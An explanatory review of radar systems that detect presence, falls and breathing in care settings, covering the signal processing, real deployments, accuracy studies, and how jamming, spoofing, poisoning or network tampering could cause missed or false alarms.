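# Attacks on radar that monitors health and human presence, and what they mean for care

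## How radar detects a person and measures breathing

Radar monitoring of health and human presence uses a small radio sensor on a wall or ceiling to detect whether someone is in a room, whether they have fallen, and how fast they are breathing. The sensor transmits a weak radio signal, and software analyses the echoes. Care homes and hospitals are interested in the method because it works in the dark, takes no pictures and needs nothing on the body. It can therefore monitor residents who forget or remove a wearable alarm, and patients whose burns or infections rule out contact sensors. An attack on such a system makes it report a person in an empty room, an empty room when someone is there, or steady breathing when a person's breathing has changed. Attackers do this through the same physical and computational steps that produce a true reading.

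In a resident's bedroom at night, the system has to distinguish an empty bed, a resident asleep in it, and a resident lying on the floor beside it. Very little moves in any of these cases, and the bed frame, wardrobe and walls always return echoes, sometimes stronger than the echo from a human body. The cases differ in whether the room contains a faint, slowly moving reflector and where that reflector is.

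### From echo to distance

Most new indoor sensors are millimetre-wave radars that work around 60 GHz, where the wavelength is 5 mm. The usual design is the frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, which transmits continuously while its frequency rises at a steady rate. Each rise is called a chirp. The chirp's slope S is the bandwidth B it sweeps divided by its duration T.

An echo from distance d returns after a delay τ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. For a bed 3 m away the delay is 20 billionths of a second. In that time the transmitter has moved on to a slightly higher frequency, so the returning echo lags behind it by a fixed amount. The receiver mixes the two signals and produces a tone at the difference, the beat frequency:

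f = Sτ = 2Sd/c

If a chirp sweeps 500 MHz in 100 microseconds, the bed at 3 m gives a tone of 100 kHz and a chair at 1.5 m gives one of 50 kHz. The radar thus converts a very short delay into a frequency that cheap electronics can measure. A furnished room returns many such tones at once. A Fourier transform splits the combined signal into its component frequencies, which sorts the reflections into slices of distance called range bins.

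An observation lasting T can separate two tones only if they differ by at least about 1/T, which is 10 kHz in the example. This limit sets the width of a bin. Putting 1/T into the beat-frequency formula gives a smallest separable distance of c/(2ST). Since ST is the swept bandwidth B, the range resolution is c/(2B), which depends only on the bandwidth and not on how long the chirp lasts. A sweep of 500 MHz gives 0.3 m and a sweep of 4 GHz gives about 4 cm. In *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection*, Trinh, Creager and Shaker (2026) recorded people in a nursing home with a 500 MHz sweep. In *Trade-Offs in FMCW Radar-Based Respiration and Heart Rate Variability*, Mura, Scazzoli and colleagues (2026) swept 5 GHz and obtained a resolution of 3 cm.

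Resolution here means the ability to separate two objects. Texas Instruments' *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (2025) distinguishes it from the accuracy with which a radar locates a single object. In a bedroom, resolution determines what shares a bin with the resident. At a resolution of 0.3 m, a sleeper's chest and the headboard may fall into the same bin, where their echoes add together. At 4 cm, they mostly fall into separate bins.

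An older and simpler sensor, here called a Doppler radar, transmits one constant frequency. Without a chirp, it has no beat frequency to convert into distance, so it measures only motion. A reflector approaching at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength, so a person walking at 1 m/s towards a 60 GHz sensor raises it by 400 Hz. Nallabolu, Rodriguez and Li (2023), in *Emulation and Malicious Attacks to Doppler and FMCW Radars*, write that Doppler radars measure motion more sensitively, while FMCW radars also measure distance. Because a Doppler radar doesn't measure distance, it is also less able to separate a person from the surroundings. Sacco, Piuzzi and colleagues (2020), in *An FMCW Radar for Localization and Vital Signs Measurement*, note that everything in the room degrades the single signal of a constant-frequency radar, whereas an FMCW radar keeps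 objects in other distance bins out of the measurement. A Doppler radar could give much the same reading for a resident breathing in bed as for one breathing on the floor.

### Breathing in the phase of the echo

When a chest rises by 4 mm, the movement shows up in the phase of the echo, meaning its position within the wave cycle. The beat frequency barely changes. In the example above, it shifts by about 130 Hz, little more than a hundredth of a bin.

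The radar signal travels to the chest, at distance d, and back, a path of 2d. Each wavelength λ of path adds one full cycle, or 2π radians, to the signal's phase. The phase is 2π × 2d/λ, or 4πd/λ, so a movement Δd changes it by 4πΔd/λ. At 60 GHz, a 4 mm chest movement changes the path by 8 mm, or 1.6 wavelengths, and shifts the phase by about 10 radians. A heartbeat movement of 0.3 mm shifts it by about 0.75 radians.

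The chest's movement depends on which side faces the sensor. Sacco and colleagues cite measurements of at most 4.33 mm at the front of the chest, 1.71 mm at the back and 1.21 mm at the side, and up to about 0.6 mm for the heartbeat. *Non-Contact Monitoring of Human Vital Signs Using FMCW Millimeter Wave Radar* gives a root-mean-square value, a kind of average, of 0.3 mm for the heartbeat. The formula converts these distances into the following phase changes at three frequencies researchers have used.

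| Movement | 60 GHz | 24 GHz | 5.8 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, front of chest (4.33 mm) | 10.9 rad | 4.4 rad | 1.1 rad |
| Breathing, back (1.71 mm) | 4.3 rad | 1.7 rad | 0.4 rad |
| Breathing, side (1.21 mm) | 3.0 rad | 1.2 rad | 0.3 rad |
| Heartbeat (0.3 mm) | 0.75 rad | 0.3 rad | 0.07 rad |

A sleeper who turns from back to side can thus cut the breathing signal to less than a third without any change in breathing.

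A radar's phase resolution is independent of its range resolution, so one sensor can measure distance coarsely and movement very finely. Turppa, Kortelainen and colleagues (2020), in *Vital Sign Monitoring Using FMCW Radar in Various Sleeping Scenarios*, hung a 24 GHz radar from the ceiling about 2 m above a bed. Its range bins were 60 cm deep, yet it measured phase to about one degree, which at that wavelength corresponds to movement of less than 0.02 mm.

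To obtain a breathing rate, the software picks the bin that holds the person and tracks its phase from chirp to chirp. Phase repeats every 2π, which at 60 GHz corresponds to 2.5 mm of chest movement, so the raw record jumps each time the chest moves that far. The software then joins the pieces into a continuous curve, a step called unwrapping. Filters separate breathing from heartbeat by frequency. *PrivyWave* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives typical bands of 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for breathing, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute, and 0.8 to 2 Hz for the heart, or 48 to 120 beats a minute.

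The breathing signal extends into the heartbeat's frequency band. *Heart Rate Variability Monitoring Based on Doppler Radar Using Deep Learning* models the chest as rising along one curve and sinking along another. This motion is far from a pure sine wave, so it contains harmonics, which are weaker components at two, three and four times the breathing rate. Someone taking 18 breaths a minute breathes at 0.3 Hz, which puts the fourth harmonic at 1.2 Hz, the same frequency as a heart beating 72 times a minute. If that harmonic is a twentieth as strong as the breathing signal, it contributes about 0.5 radians, compared with 0.75 from the heartbeat.

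Mura and colleagues filtered out the breathing rate and its harmonics before they searched for the heartbeat. This also weakens a heartbeat signal that falls on a harmonic. With one man sitting still, they measured average errors of 0.8 breaths and 3.2 beats a minute at the best distance, around 70 cm. Measures of the variation from beat to beat and breath to breath were typically off by more than 15 to 30 per cent. Turppa and colleagues reported average errors of 3.6 per cent for heart rate and 9.1 per cent for breathing in ten volunteers, who lay in four positions and deliberately breathed shallowly for part of the time. Both results come from staged sessions with cooperative adults, so they don't establish how well the radar would perform in real care.

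Body movement disrupts the measurement more than harmonics do. The phase of a bin records all movement within it, and a rolling shoulder travels centimetres, while the heart moves the skin by a fraction of a millimetre. Unwrapping also fails when the reflector moves more than a quarter of a wavelength between readings, because the direction of the phase change becomes ambiguous. At 60 GHz that limit is 1.25 mm, and a shoulder moving at 5 cm/s exceeds it even at 30 readings a second. *Vital Signs Monitoring with mmWave OFDM JCAS System* (2025) tested a related millimetre-wave system that combines sensing with communication. When a person moved about while sitting at a desk, the system measured 15 breaths per minute instead of the true 18 and gave no heart rate. Researchers have developed corrections for random movement, but *VitalFR3* (2026) lists it among the practical conditions that still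 affect such measurements. Gaps in the record are routine, so a missing heart rate is weak evidence of deliberate interference.

### Telling a still person from furniture

Radar software finds a walking person easily. The phase of an echo changes from one chirp to the next in proportion to the reflecting object's speed. A second Fourier transform, taken across a group of chirps, sorts the echoes in each range bin by speed, which separates the person from furniture, whose speed is zero.

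A sleeper's chest that moves 4 mm in and out 15 times a minute never exceeds about 3 mm/s. In the main configuration that Mura and colleagues tested, the smallest speed difference the radar could distinguish was about 0.16 m/s, roughly fifty times larger. Within one group of chirps, a sleeper and a wardrobe therefore fall in the same cell, and the radar can tell them apart only by observing them for several seconds.

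One way to remove echoes from stationary objects is to keep a running average of every cell and subtract it. The filter needs careful tuning, because one that removes furniture thoroughly also removes much of the echo from a person who hardly moves. Another way is to measure variation directly. Sacco and colleagues seated volunteers 1.5 m from a radar, with a desk and computers a metre behind them, and computed how much the signal in each range bin varied over 30 seconds. When a volunteer sat sideways, the furniture appeared in the plain echo profile but not in the profile of variation, where the person was still visible. Mura and colleagues scored each cell by combining the variability of its phase, weighted 0.7, with its signal strength, weighted 0.3.

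In practice, radar detects a motionless person when the phase of the signal varies in the pattern a breathing chest would cause. This test is sensible for a bedroom where nobody is trying to deceive the sensor, but it doesn't check that a chest caused the variation. Nallabolu and colleagues based their threat model on that missing check.

The direction of an echo helps to distinguish the bed from the floor. In a sensor with several receiving antennas, the echo reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment. For two antennas half a wavelength apart, an echo arriving at angle θ from straight ahead produces a phase difference of π sin θ, from which the software computes the angle. The software then maps the room by distance and direction, with bright cells where echoes are strong.

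The software next decides which bright cells count as detections. Because background strength varies across the room, the standard method, called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, sets a separate threshold for each cell. The software averages the strength of the surrounding cells, leaving out the nearest ones in case the person's own echo has spilled into them. It then multiplies that average by a sensitivity factor and declares a detection if the cell is stronger than the result. The threshold is high near a reflective wall and low in an open part of the room, which keeps the rate of false detections roughly even. Since the threshold depends on the surrounding cells, anything that strengthens them can hide a person without changing the person's own echo.

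CFAR already works poorly on people at rest, because it works best on compact echoes and a body on a sofa gives a broad, smeared one. Trinh and Shaker (2026), in *Lightweight Range–Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection*, recorded three people standing, sitting and lying in a long-term-care room. The ordinary form of CFAR located the three people in 68, 51 and 58 per cent of frames (complete radar snapshots) on average. It found one person lying on the sofa in only 33 per cent. Their alternative, which keeps the brightest cells in the map and looks for the largest connected patch, raised the averages to between 92 and 95 per cent. However, every recording in the comparison had someone in the room, and a rule that always keeps the brightest cells could also find a patch in an empty room.

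The nursing-home study by Trinh, Creager and Shaker included empty rooms. They joined neighbouring CFAR detections into patches and counted a person as present if any patch was large enough. They set the sensitivity so that 1 per cent of empty-room frames produced a false detection. At that setting, conventional processing of the distance-and-direction map detected a person in 64 per cent of occupied frames. Sampling the speed axis more finely around zero, where breathing appears, raised that to 92 per cent.

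### Recognising a fall

Radar systems recognise a fall from the speeds of the body's moving parts. The torso and each swinging arm or leg have their own speeds, which form a micro-Doppler signature when plotted over time. To compute it, the software selects the range bin that holds the person, cuts the signal into short overlapping stretches and applies a Fourier transform to each. This produces an image with time on one axis, speed on the other, and brightness showing the strength of the echo. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, then assigns the image to a category such as "fall" or "walking".

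Ratto, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living*, examined what a fall-detection network relies on. They simulated a ceiling radar in a furnished room and generated 2,880 clips, half showing falls and half showing activities such as walking, crouching and jumping. A fall appears in the radar signature as a brief burst of high speed followed by near stillness, whereas the other activities show lower speeds over a longer time. A small network classified 99 per cent of test clips correctly when given the full signature. When given only the peak strength at each speed and distance, with no record of their order in time, the same network classified 89 per cent correctly and labelled about one in six harmless movements as falls.

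The sequence therefore carries much of the information, and a person who falls slowly may not produce it. Ratto and colleagues point out that most radar fall detectors learn from staged falls by young volunteers, which under-represent slow collapses and fainting. Their own simulation left out receiver noise and hardware faults, so its 99 per cent figure applies to a clean signal.

A system can compensate by looking for a person lying on the floor after a fall. In Trinh, Thai and colleagues' *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), seven people lay still at five places on the floor of a furnished care-facility room. The aim was to detect what clinicians call a long lie, an hour or more on the floor after a fall. The sensor maker's own processing detected the person in 82 per cent of frames on average, and an improved version did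 so in 92 per cent. Some individual results were much lower, such as 27 and 40 per cent respectively for one person at one location.

### From reading to alarm, and where an attacker can enter

Usable systems apply an alert rule to the classifier's output instead of calling a nurse on the basis of one frame. At ten frames a second, an empty room produces 864,000 frames a day, so a false detection rate of 1 per cent would mean more than 8,000 false readings. Trinh, Thai and colleagues describe a rule that triggers an alert only if the radar detects someone on the floor in a large fraction of frames over a period such as 20 seconds. Such a rule suppresses scattered errors well, but not persistent ones. If it requires a detection in more than half the frames, the person whom the radar detected in 27 per cent of them could lie there indefinitely without an alert.

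Data from the sensor pass through signal processing, a classifier and an alert rule. Any alert then goes over a network to a pager, phone or control room, where someone decides whether to go and look. An attacker can enter this chain at four places.

Attacks through the radio path are specific to radar. Jamming drowns out the echoes with noise so that the sensor gives no useful reading, while spoofing supplies a false but believable echo. In *A Review on Radar-Based Human Detection Techniques*, Buyukakkaslar, Erturk and Aydin (2024) list the aims of spoofing as creating ghost objects, preventing the detection of particular targets, and altering the information about them. They consider spoofing considerably harder to detect than jamming. Nallabolu and colleagues explain that this is because a jammed radar produces no meaningful output, while a good spoofed target closely resembles a real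 one. In a care home, jamming is easier to detect only if the software reports unusable data as a fault rather than as an empty room.

Attackers can also target the model. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, but only slightly, to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer, such as "sitting" for a fall. The altered input may still look like an ordinary signature to an engineer who inspects it. Data poisoning instead corrupts the examples or labels from which the model learns, so the damage occurs before installation and persists in every sensor that runs the model. Recordings of real falls are scarce, so a developer who relies on a few shared collections has little to check them against. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference text from the US standards institute NIST, lists both poisoning and evasion, which includes adversarial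 examples, among the main classes of attack on machine learning.

The seriousness of a laboratory attack depends partly on how much the attacker must know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target system, while a black-box attack proceeds without knowledge of its inner workings. *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of NIST's scheme by the digital-policy project CADE, describes black-box attackers as having only limited access. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but a successful black-box attack is closer to what an outsider could do to a product in use. The attacker's knowledge also matters on the radio path. Manufacturers do not publish the chirp parameters of their sensors, but Nallabolu and colleagues cite earlier work that identified these parameters remotely from the transmissions, so keeping the waveform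 secret offers limited protection.

The network is the fourth entry point, and attacking it requires no knowledge of radar. Someone who can block, delay or forge the message between the sensor and the responder can leave a correct detection unanswered, or send staff to a room where nothing has happened.

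## How radar came into homes, care homes and wards

Engineers could measure breathing by radar long before anyone sold a radar for a bedroom. In the 1990s the American engineer E. F. Greneker built the Radar Vital Signs Monitor, a Doppler radar that detected the chest movements of Olympic athletes from more than 10 metres away. *Advances in Respiratory Monitoring*, a review of breathing sensors, lists it among the first contactless systems. Fall detection became a research field of its own, and *A Survey on Radar-Based Fall Detection* (2023) covers 74 articles published since 2000.

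Cheap standard hardware brought radar monitoring out of the laboratory. *A survey on machine learning approaches for vital sign monitoring using radar* (Shirazi, Yongchareon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers increasingly bought their radars instead of building them. FMCW radars produced about two thirds of the datasets, and several groups used the same few Texas Instruments chips. In July 2026 the Japanese chip maker Asahi Kasei Microdevices began mass production of a module that holds a millimetre-wave radar and its antennas in a 23 mm square. Manufacturers that use the module do not have to design the antennas themselves, according to RF Globalnet's *Asahi Kasei Microdevices Begins Mass Production Of Camera Less Modules*, so a company with no radio engineers can now build a bedroom or bathroom monitor. Shared hardware also means that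 a weakness in one common chip could appear in many products.

Some radars have passed review as medical devices. Two records from the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA's *The Circadia C300 System (C300)* (2026) and the FDA's *Sleepiz One+ (Model 2.5)* (2026), give the dates of the main American clearances:

| Device | First listed clearance |
|---|---|
| Circadia C100 | June 2020 |
| Xandar Kardian XK300 | April 2021 |
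| Sleepiz One+ | August 2023 |
| Neteera 130H-Plus | February 2024 |
| Circadia C200 | May 2024 |
| Circadia C300 | February 2026 |

A cleared monitor isn't necessarily an emergency alarm. The FDA (2026) cleared the C300 as a cardiac monitor, and its app can notify a user when it has obtained no heart rate for eight hours. This can help reveal a badly placed sensor, but it is far too slow for a collapse. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) describes the Sleepiz One+ as a bedside Doppler radar whose recordings clinicians can review afterwards. The Norwegian Guardian M10, which has European class IIb approval, is closer to a conventional ward monitor and raises alarms when breathing becomes too slow or too fast.

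### Public programmes

Chinese local governments are installing thousands of radar devices in homes. In Nanjing, the Ninghai Road subdistrict began a trial at the end of 2023 in the homes of very old people and people living alone. The trial had reached 1,443 households by July 2026, according to 紫牛新闻's local news report *毫米波雷达紧急预警 “铁脚板”极速响应救援* (2026). Gulou district, which includes the subdistrict, plans to fit radar and similar devices in about 10,000 households of older people in particular difficulty. In the coastal city of Xiamen, nearly 4,500 older people have radar or other smart sensors connected to a municipal platform, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (2026).

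Other programmes are still small. *跌倒报警器“智能守护”独居老人* (2026), an article in Beijing's official newspaper, 北京日报, reports that a neighbourhood in the city chose 26 households for a first trial of a palm-sized 60 GHz fall detector mounted on the ceiling. Malaysia plans to equip up to 50 homes at Razak Mansion, a Kuala Lumpur housing estate where more than 60 per cent of residents are older adults. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) reported in November that organisers had yet to buy the equipment and expected to start early in 2027. The trial will combine radar with thermal sensors and run for six months. It is partly meant to find out whether the running costs allow a wider rollout.

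In Britain, care homes and councils buy radar directly from suppliers. The sensor maker Vayyar (2026) says staff at Denham Manor, a 42-bed Care UK home, use its radar to look for changes in a resident's movement that might precede a fall. Vayyar (2026) also credits its sensors with halving the home's rate of falls, and with eliminating long lies and hospital admissions in a large installation for Essex County Council. These accounts come from the seller. A home that installs sensors may also change its staffing or night checks, so a drop in falls doesn't show how much the radar contributed.

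Public programmes also report mostly their successes. The Xiamen platform had helped more than 110 people with sudden health problems and led to the rescue of seven who had fallen. One Gulou community with radar in the homes of 87 residents reported three rescues after falls. *A Survey on Radar-Based Fall Detection* cites an official American estimate that one in four older adults falls each year. At that rate, more than 1,100 of Xiamen's 4,500 participants would fall in a year. Many people get up unaided, some fall outdoors, and some of the sensors are new or of another kind, so the low number of rescues doesn't prove that the system missed a thousand emergencies. But a count of rescues doesn't show how many falls the radar detected or how many false alarms it raised.

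### Why organisers chose radar over cameras and wristbands

People object to being watched in the rooms where falls matter most. At the Beijing neighbourhood's information meeting, residents asked whether the device would record them all day. Staff answered that it took no pictures and collected no audio, and many residents signed up on the spot. *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings* (Ritter-Herschbach, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses heard the same worry during a trial of 16 Neteera sensors in a German hospital. Many patients first thought the sensor was filming them, but the nurses recalled none who refused it after an explanation.

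A wristband raises fewer objections of this kind, but the wearer has to keep it on and charged. Ravindran, della Monica and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Contactless Monitoring of Heart Rate, Breathing Rate, and Breathing Disturbance*, point out that removing it for a shower, recharging it and using its app may be too much for people with cognitive impairment. A radar runs on mains power, and the resident doesn't have to do anything. Nurses on the German wards valued being able to measure breathing at night without waking anyone, which they wouldn't otherwise have done. Radar also suits mental health units, where fittings must not give patients anything to tie a ligature to. *Improving the Accuracy of mmWave Radar for Ethical Patient Monitoring* notes that the waves pass through plastic, so a safe housing can enclose the sensor completely.

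Radar is more private than a camera, but its data can still show when a resident goes to bed, how long they spend in the bathroom and how they breathe. The University of Arizona's *WARE-Care*, a research system for nursing facilities, reconstructs a person's moving skeleton from radar points, without facial detail. In *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the health-law scholar Deng Yong classes older people's health and location data as highly sensitive. Deng warns that organisations may collect too much of it, and that there are still no rules on who may consent for a person who has lost capacity.

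The Beijing staff also assured residents that the device normally stays in silent standby. It may send no alerts in that state, but the staff explained at the same meeting that it has to keep observing posture to notice a fall.

Cost is another drawback of radar. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* lists radar's need for dedicated hardware and careful calibration as drawbacks compared with systems that reuse ordinary Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals. The privacy that residents value also makes errors harder to investigate, because a carer who doubts a radar alert has no picture to check, as they would with a camera, and has to phone or go to the room.

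### What happened after an alarm in Wuxi

林 and 乐 describe an incident in Wuxi that shows how much human work follows an alert. A millimetre-wave radar monitored an older woman, whom they call Grandma Li, in bed. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, it sent a bed-exit alert. A customer-service worker responded within three seconds, saw that the system showed nobody near the device, and phoned her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker called her family, who set out for her home. At 1:26 a relative phoned back to say she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The worker confirmed the details and called an ambulance at 1:29. When the service phoned the next day, the family said she was stable.

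The relative's call came 16 minutes after the alert, and the ambulance call three minutes later. The radar had detected an empty bed, not the fall, which happened in another room. An empty bed at one in the morning usually means a trip to the toilet, but the unanswered calls made the absence suspicious. Only the relative's visit established what had happened. The published account doesn't give the time of the fall, so the 16 minutes don't measure how long she lay there.

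In Nanjing in July 2026, a community worker's phone showed an alert for a Mr Zhao, who lived alone. He didn't answer the phone. Two workers went to his home, knocked until they heard a weak reply, and learned that he had fallen while getting out of bed and couldn't stand or open the door. With the family's agreement, the workers called an ambulance and asked the police to bring a locksmith. 紫牛新闻 gives no times for these steps, but its account shows that responders may still be locked out after a correct alert.

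In the Beijing trial, software does some of this work. When the sensor detects a fall, it sends a warning to the monitoring platform. If the person hasn't got up after 150 seconds, the system phones and texts the emergency contacts. The delay spares the family a call when someone merely stumbles or sits down on the floor, but it also means they hear about a serious fall two and a half minutes later.

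These checks catch only false alarms. If the radar wrongly shows an empty bed, a phone call to the resident will probably reveal the error. If it wrongly shows that the resident is still in bed, nobody phones. In Wuxi, a reading of steady breathing at 1:10 would have given the customer-service worker no reason to act. The Beijing households' kit partly addresses this with a wall cord and a voice alarm that responds to a cry for help. Neither depends on the radar, but the resident must be conscious and able to pull the cord or shout.

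### Accuracy in breathing and heart rate

Radar measures the breathing of a resting patient well. In *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward*, Toften, Kjellstadli and colleagues (2024) tested the Guardian M10 on 32 adults in an emergency ward in Trondheim, for a median of 42 minutes each. The Guardian M10 is an ultra-wideband radar, which sends very short pulses over a broad band of frequencies, in this case around 7.3 GHz. They compared it with a reference instrument that combined belts around the chest and abdomen with a nasal airflow sensor. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the two agreed to within about 1.2 breaths a minute.

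For the typical patient, the radar produced a valid rate 87 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on whether it stood on a trolley or hung from a fixed arm. For one patient, the fixed unit did so only 27 per cent of the time. No gap in the readings lasted longer than five minutes.

Toften and colleagues also report no missed or false alarms, but the trial did little to test them. The device alerts below 8 and above 30 breaths a minute, and every patient's average rate was between 8.8 and 27.6. The researchers also paused the recording during medical examinations. The manufacturer, Vitalthings, employs some of the researchers and needed the trial for European approval. The result supports using the radar on resting patients, but it is weaker evidence for patients who are deteriorating or restless.

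The device also counts breaths over the previous minute. If someone who takes 15 breaths a minute stops breathing for 20 seconds, the count falls to about 10 and stays above the alarm limit. This averaging steadies the display, but it can hide a short pause.

*Development of remote radar based vital sign acquisition for emergency department* reports on a larger study of 315 patients with minor complaints in three emergency departments. Staff measured each patient for 150 seconds with a radar from the company ELTA Systems and with a standard bedside monitor. When the radar gave a result, its limits of agreement with the monitor, which cover 95 per cent of differences, were at most 1.6 breaths and 4.7 beats a minute. But it gave a breathing rate for only 76 per cent of the patients analysed and a heart rate for 70 per cent. The error figures leave out the patients it could not measure, so the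 share of successful readings matters too.

Evidence on how well radar monitors older people over a whole night is limited. Ravindran and colleagues studied 35 adults aged 65 to 83, about half of whom had moderate to severe sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. The participants used contactless sensor mats under their mattresses at home for one to two weeks, then spent a night in a sleep laboratory. The researchers used a bedside radar only in the laboratory, with the second group of 17 people, and only to measure breathing. Its minute-by-minute error averaged at most 1.6 breaths a minute, which is good for this age group but doesn't show how the radar would perform in a participant's own bedroom.

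Heart rate remains harder to measure than breathing, because breathing moves the chest much further than the heart does. In *Evaluation of Lateral Radar Positioning for Vital Sign Monitoring*, Hornig, Szmola and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by moving the sensor. They placed 60 GHz radars above a bed, on the bedside table and at the foot end. All three measured breathing about equally well, but heart rate from the radar at the foot end agreed best with the electrocardiogram. From there, the legs, torso and head lie at different distances, so they fall into different range bins, and the legs pulse with each heartbeat but don't move with breathing. The study began with eleven healthy adults under 46 and ended with six usable nights. The researchers lost two nights because a radar failed to record, and three because they couldn't synchronise the recordings.

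Liebetruth, Kehe and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Literature Review Regarding Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Measurement*, found that measurements deviated by at most 5 per cent in 37 per cent of the breathing studies and 48 per cent of the heart-rate studies. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the shares rose to 85 and 87 per cent. Most of the experiments are small. In the datasets that Shirazi and colleagues examined, 38 per cent had ten subjects or fewer, and only 19 per cent had more than 25. Data from sick patients are especially scarce. *Radar Multiple Bin Selection for Breathing and Heart Rate Monitoring*, which covers acute stroke, found no other overnight radar studies in stroke patients and only five in other groups, of which two reported heart rates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Research Trends in mmWave Technologies for Medical Applications*,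 still list clinical validation as an open problem.

Nurses judge such a system by whether it shows a reading when they need one. In the German study, one nurse on the geriatric ward timed 31 measurements. Reading pulse and breathing from the radar took 20 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds by hand. In five of the 31 cases the values didn't appear when the nurse wanted them, and in two more the system had logged the user out.

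Nurses on the two participating wards reached opposite conclusions about the radar. On a scale from 0 to 300, where lower scores mean more willingness to use the device, geriatric nurses averaged 28 after four weeks and dialysis nurses averaged 200. Dialysis staff already had continuously updated electrocardiograms, whereas the radar reading stayed unchanged for unknown periods and sometimes disagreed with the monitor. Only four dialysis nurses answered the questionnaire, but their reason could plausibly apply at many other hospitals. Radar adds most where nurses would otherwise count breaths only a few times a day.

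### Staged falls and real falls

Published accuracy for radar fall detection is often very high. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* cites a 60 GHz system that correctly classified about 96 per cent of more than 700 recordings made in three bathrooms and two other rooms. *Revolutionizing Fall Detection*, a developers' account of an ultra-wideband system, reports strong reliability in a simulated apartment, even with people new to the system. But *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* notes that researchers have tested many fall detectors mainly on staged falls by young volunteers. These tests therefore have the same weakness as the training data.

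Figures on how well radar detects real falls by older people are hard to find, so studies of other sensors have to serve as a guide. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* used cameras to monitor people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders in a care facility, and compared the software's alerts with the falls staff reported. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* followed 16 older people who wore a motion sensor in daily life.

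| Method | Observation | Real falls detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with AI | 267 days | 39 of 74 (53%) | about 0.2 a day |
| Staff reports, same facility | 267 days | 21 of 74 (28%) | none |
| Worn motion sensor | 15,500 hours | 12 of 15 (80%) | about 1.2 a day |

The camera system detected only half the falls, but that was nearly twice as many as the staff reported. This supports using automatic detection, even of modest quality. After an update, the system detected 23 of 34 falls, but more than half of its alerts were still false. The same few residents fell repeatedly, so these percentages could be quite different in another facility.

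The worn sensor's record shows how false alarms accumulate when falls are rare. Its wearers fell about once in every thousand hours. A rate of 0.049 false alarms an hour amounts to about 760 over 15,500 hours, or more than 60 for each fall detected. This is hard to see from laboratory accuracy, because a test set may contain as many falls as harmless movements. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* describes a worn detector that correctly dismissed 95.5 per cent of harmless movements but gave more than five false alarms an hour. Even the most promising method in that work, which caught over 80 per cent of real falls, gave a false alarm every two hours.

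These numbers do not transfer directly to radar, which has different blind spots. Still, given these results, it would be unwise to expect 96 per cent in a bedroom, and a buyer should ask for the share of real falls detected and the number of false alarms per day.

Programmes that watch for absence or inactivity can also produce many false alarms. In Shanghai's Putuo district, a service checks on older people when their water meters show almost no use. It received 953 warnings in one month, 央视新闻 reports, and most were for people who were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital. Similarly, a radar can detect that a bed is empty but not where the person went.

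### Errors that need no attacker

Poor placement is the best-documented cause of failure on wards. Nurses in the German study found that readings dropped out when someone raised or moved the bed, when the sensor was badly positioned, or when the overhead frame that patients use to pull themselves up got in the way. A nurse then had to walk to the bedside to find out why the display was blank, which cancelled the time saved. Toften and colleagues kept each patient within 45 degrees of straight ahead of the sensor, which a busy ward can't always do. Placement also determines which rooms the system covers, as the fall in Wuxi showed.

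Ordinary bedding causes less trouble. Hornig and colleagues explain that millimetre waves pass through sheets and clothing, and that water in the skin then reflects most of them. Wet fabric interferes more, because the water in it absorbs and reflects the waves before they reach the body.

Two people in one room can cause a more dangerous error. A couple in a double bed may be at almost the same distance from a ceiling radar, so that both chests fall into one range bin and their echoes add together. Suppose one sleeper takes 14 breaths a minute and the other 18. If the first stops breathing, the phase in that bin still varies 18 times a minute, and the software can keep reporting a normal rate. Separating the two by direction helps, but Shirazi and colleagues still list monitoring several people as an unsolved problem. Some systems also track a carer's path around the bed to infer whether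 the resident has been turned or helped up, which 林 and 乐 describe as part of deciding whether to raise an alarm. A visitor who stands in the same place could mislead such a system.

Pets and fans can make an empty room look occupied, because radar detects a still person from slow, regular movement. Field studies seldom count these errors. A sleeping cat or dog commonly takes 15 to 30 breaths a minute, well within the human range, and Asahi Kasei Microdevices advertises that its module can detect the breathing and posture of pets. Software can tell a cat from a person by its smaller echo, but a large dog on the bed is harder to rule out. A fan that swings from side to side and back every eight seconds completes 7.5 cycles a minute, and a curtain in its draught moves at the same rate. Both fall inside the usual band for breathing, which starts at 6 cycles a minute.

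Radars can also interfere with each other, since sensors in neighbouring rooms may share a frequency band and a plasterboard wall blocks only part of the signal. If a stray chirp has a different slope from the radar's own, the frequency difference between them changes rapidly, and the stray signal spreads across many range bins as a burst of noise. The burst raises the CFAR threshold, so the radar may briefly lose a faint chest echo. If the slopes match, the frequency difference stays constant, as it does for a real echo, and the radar detects an object where there is none.

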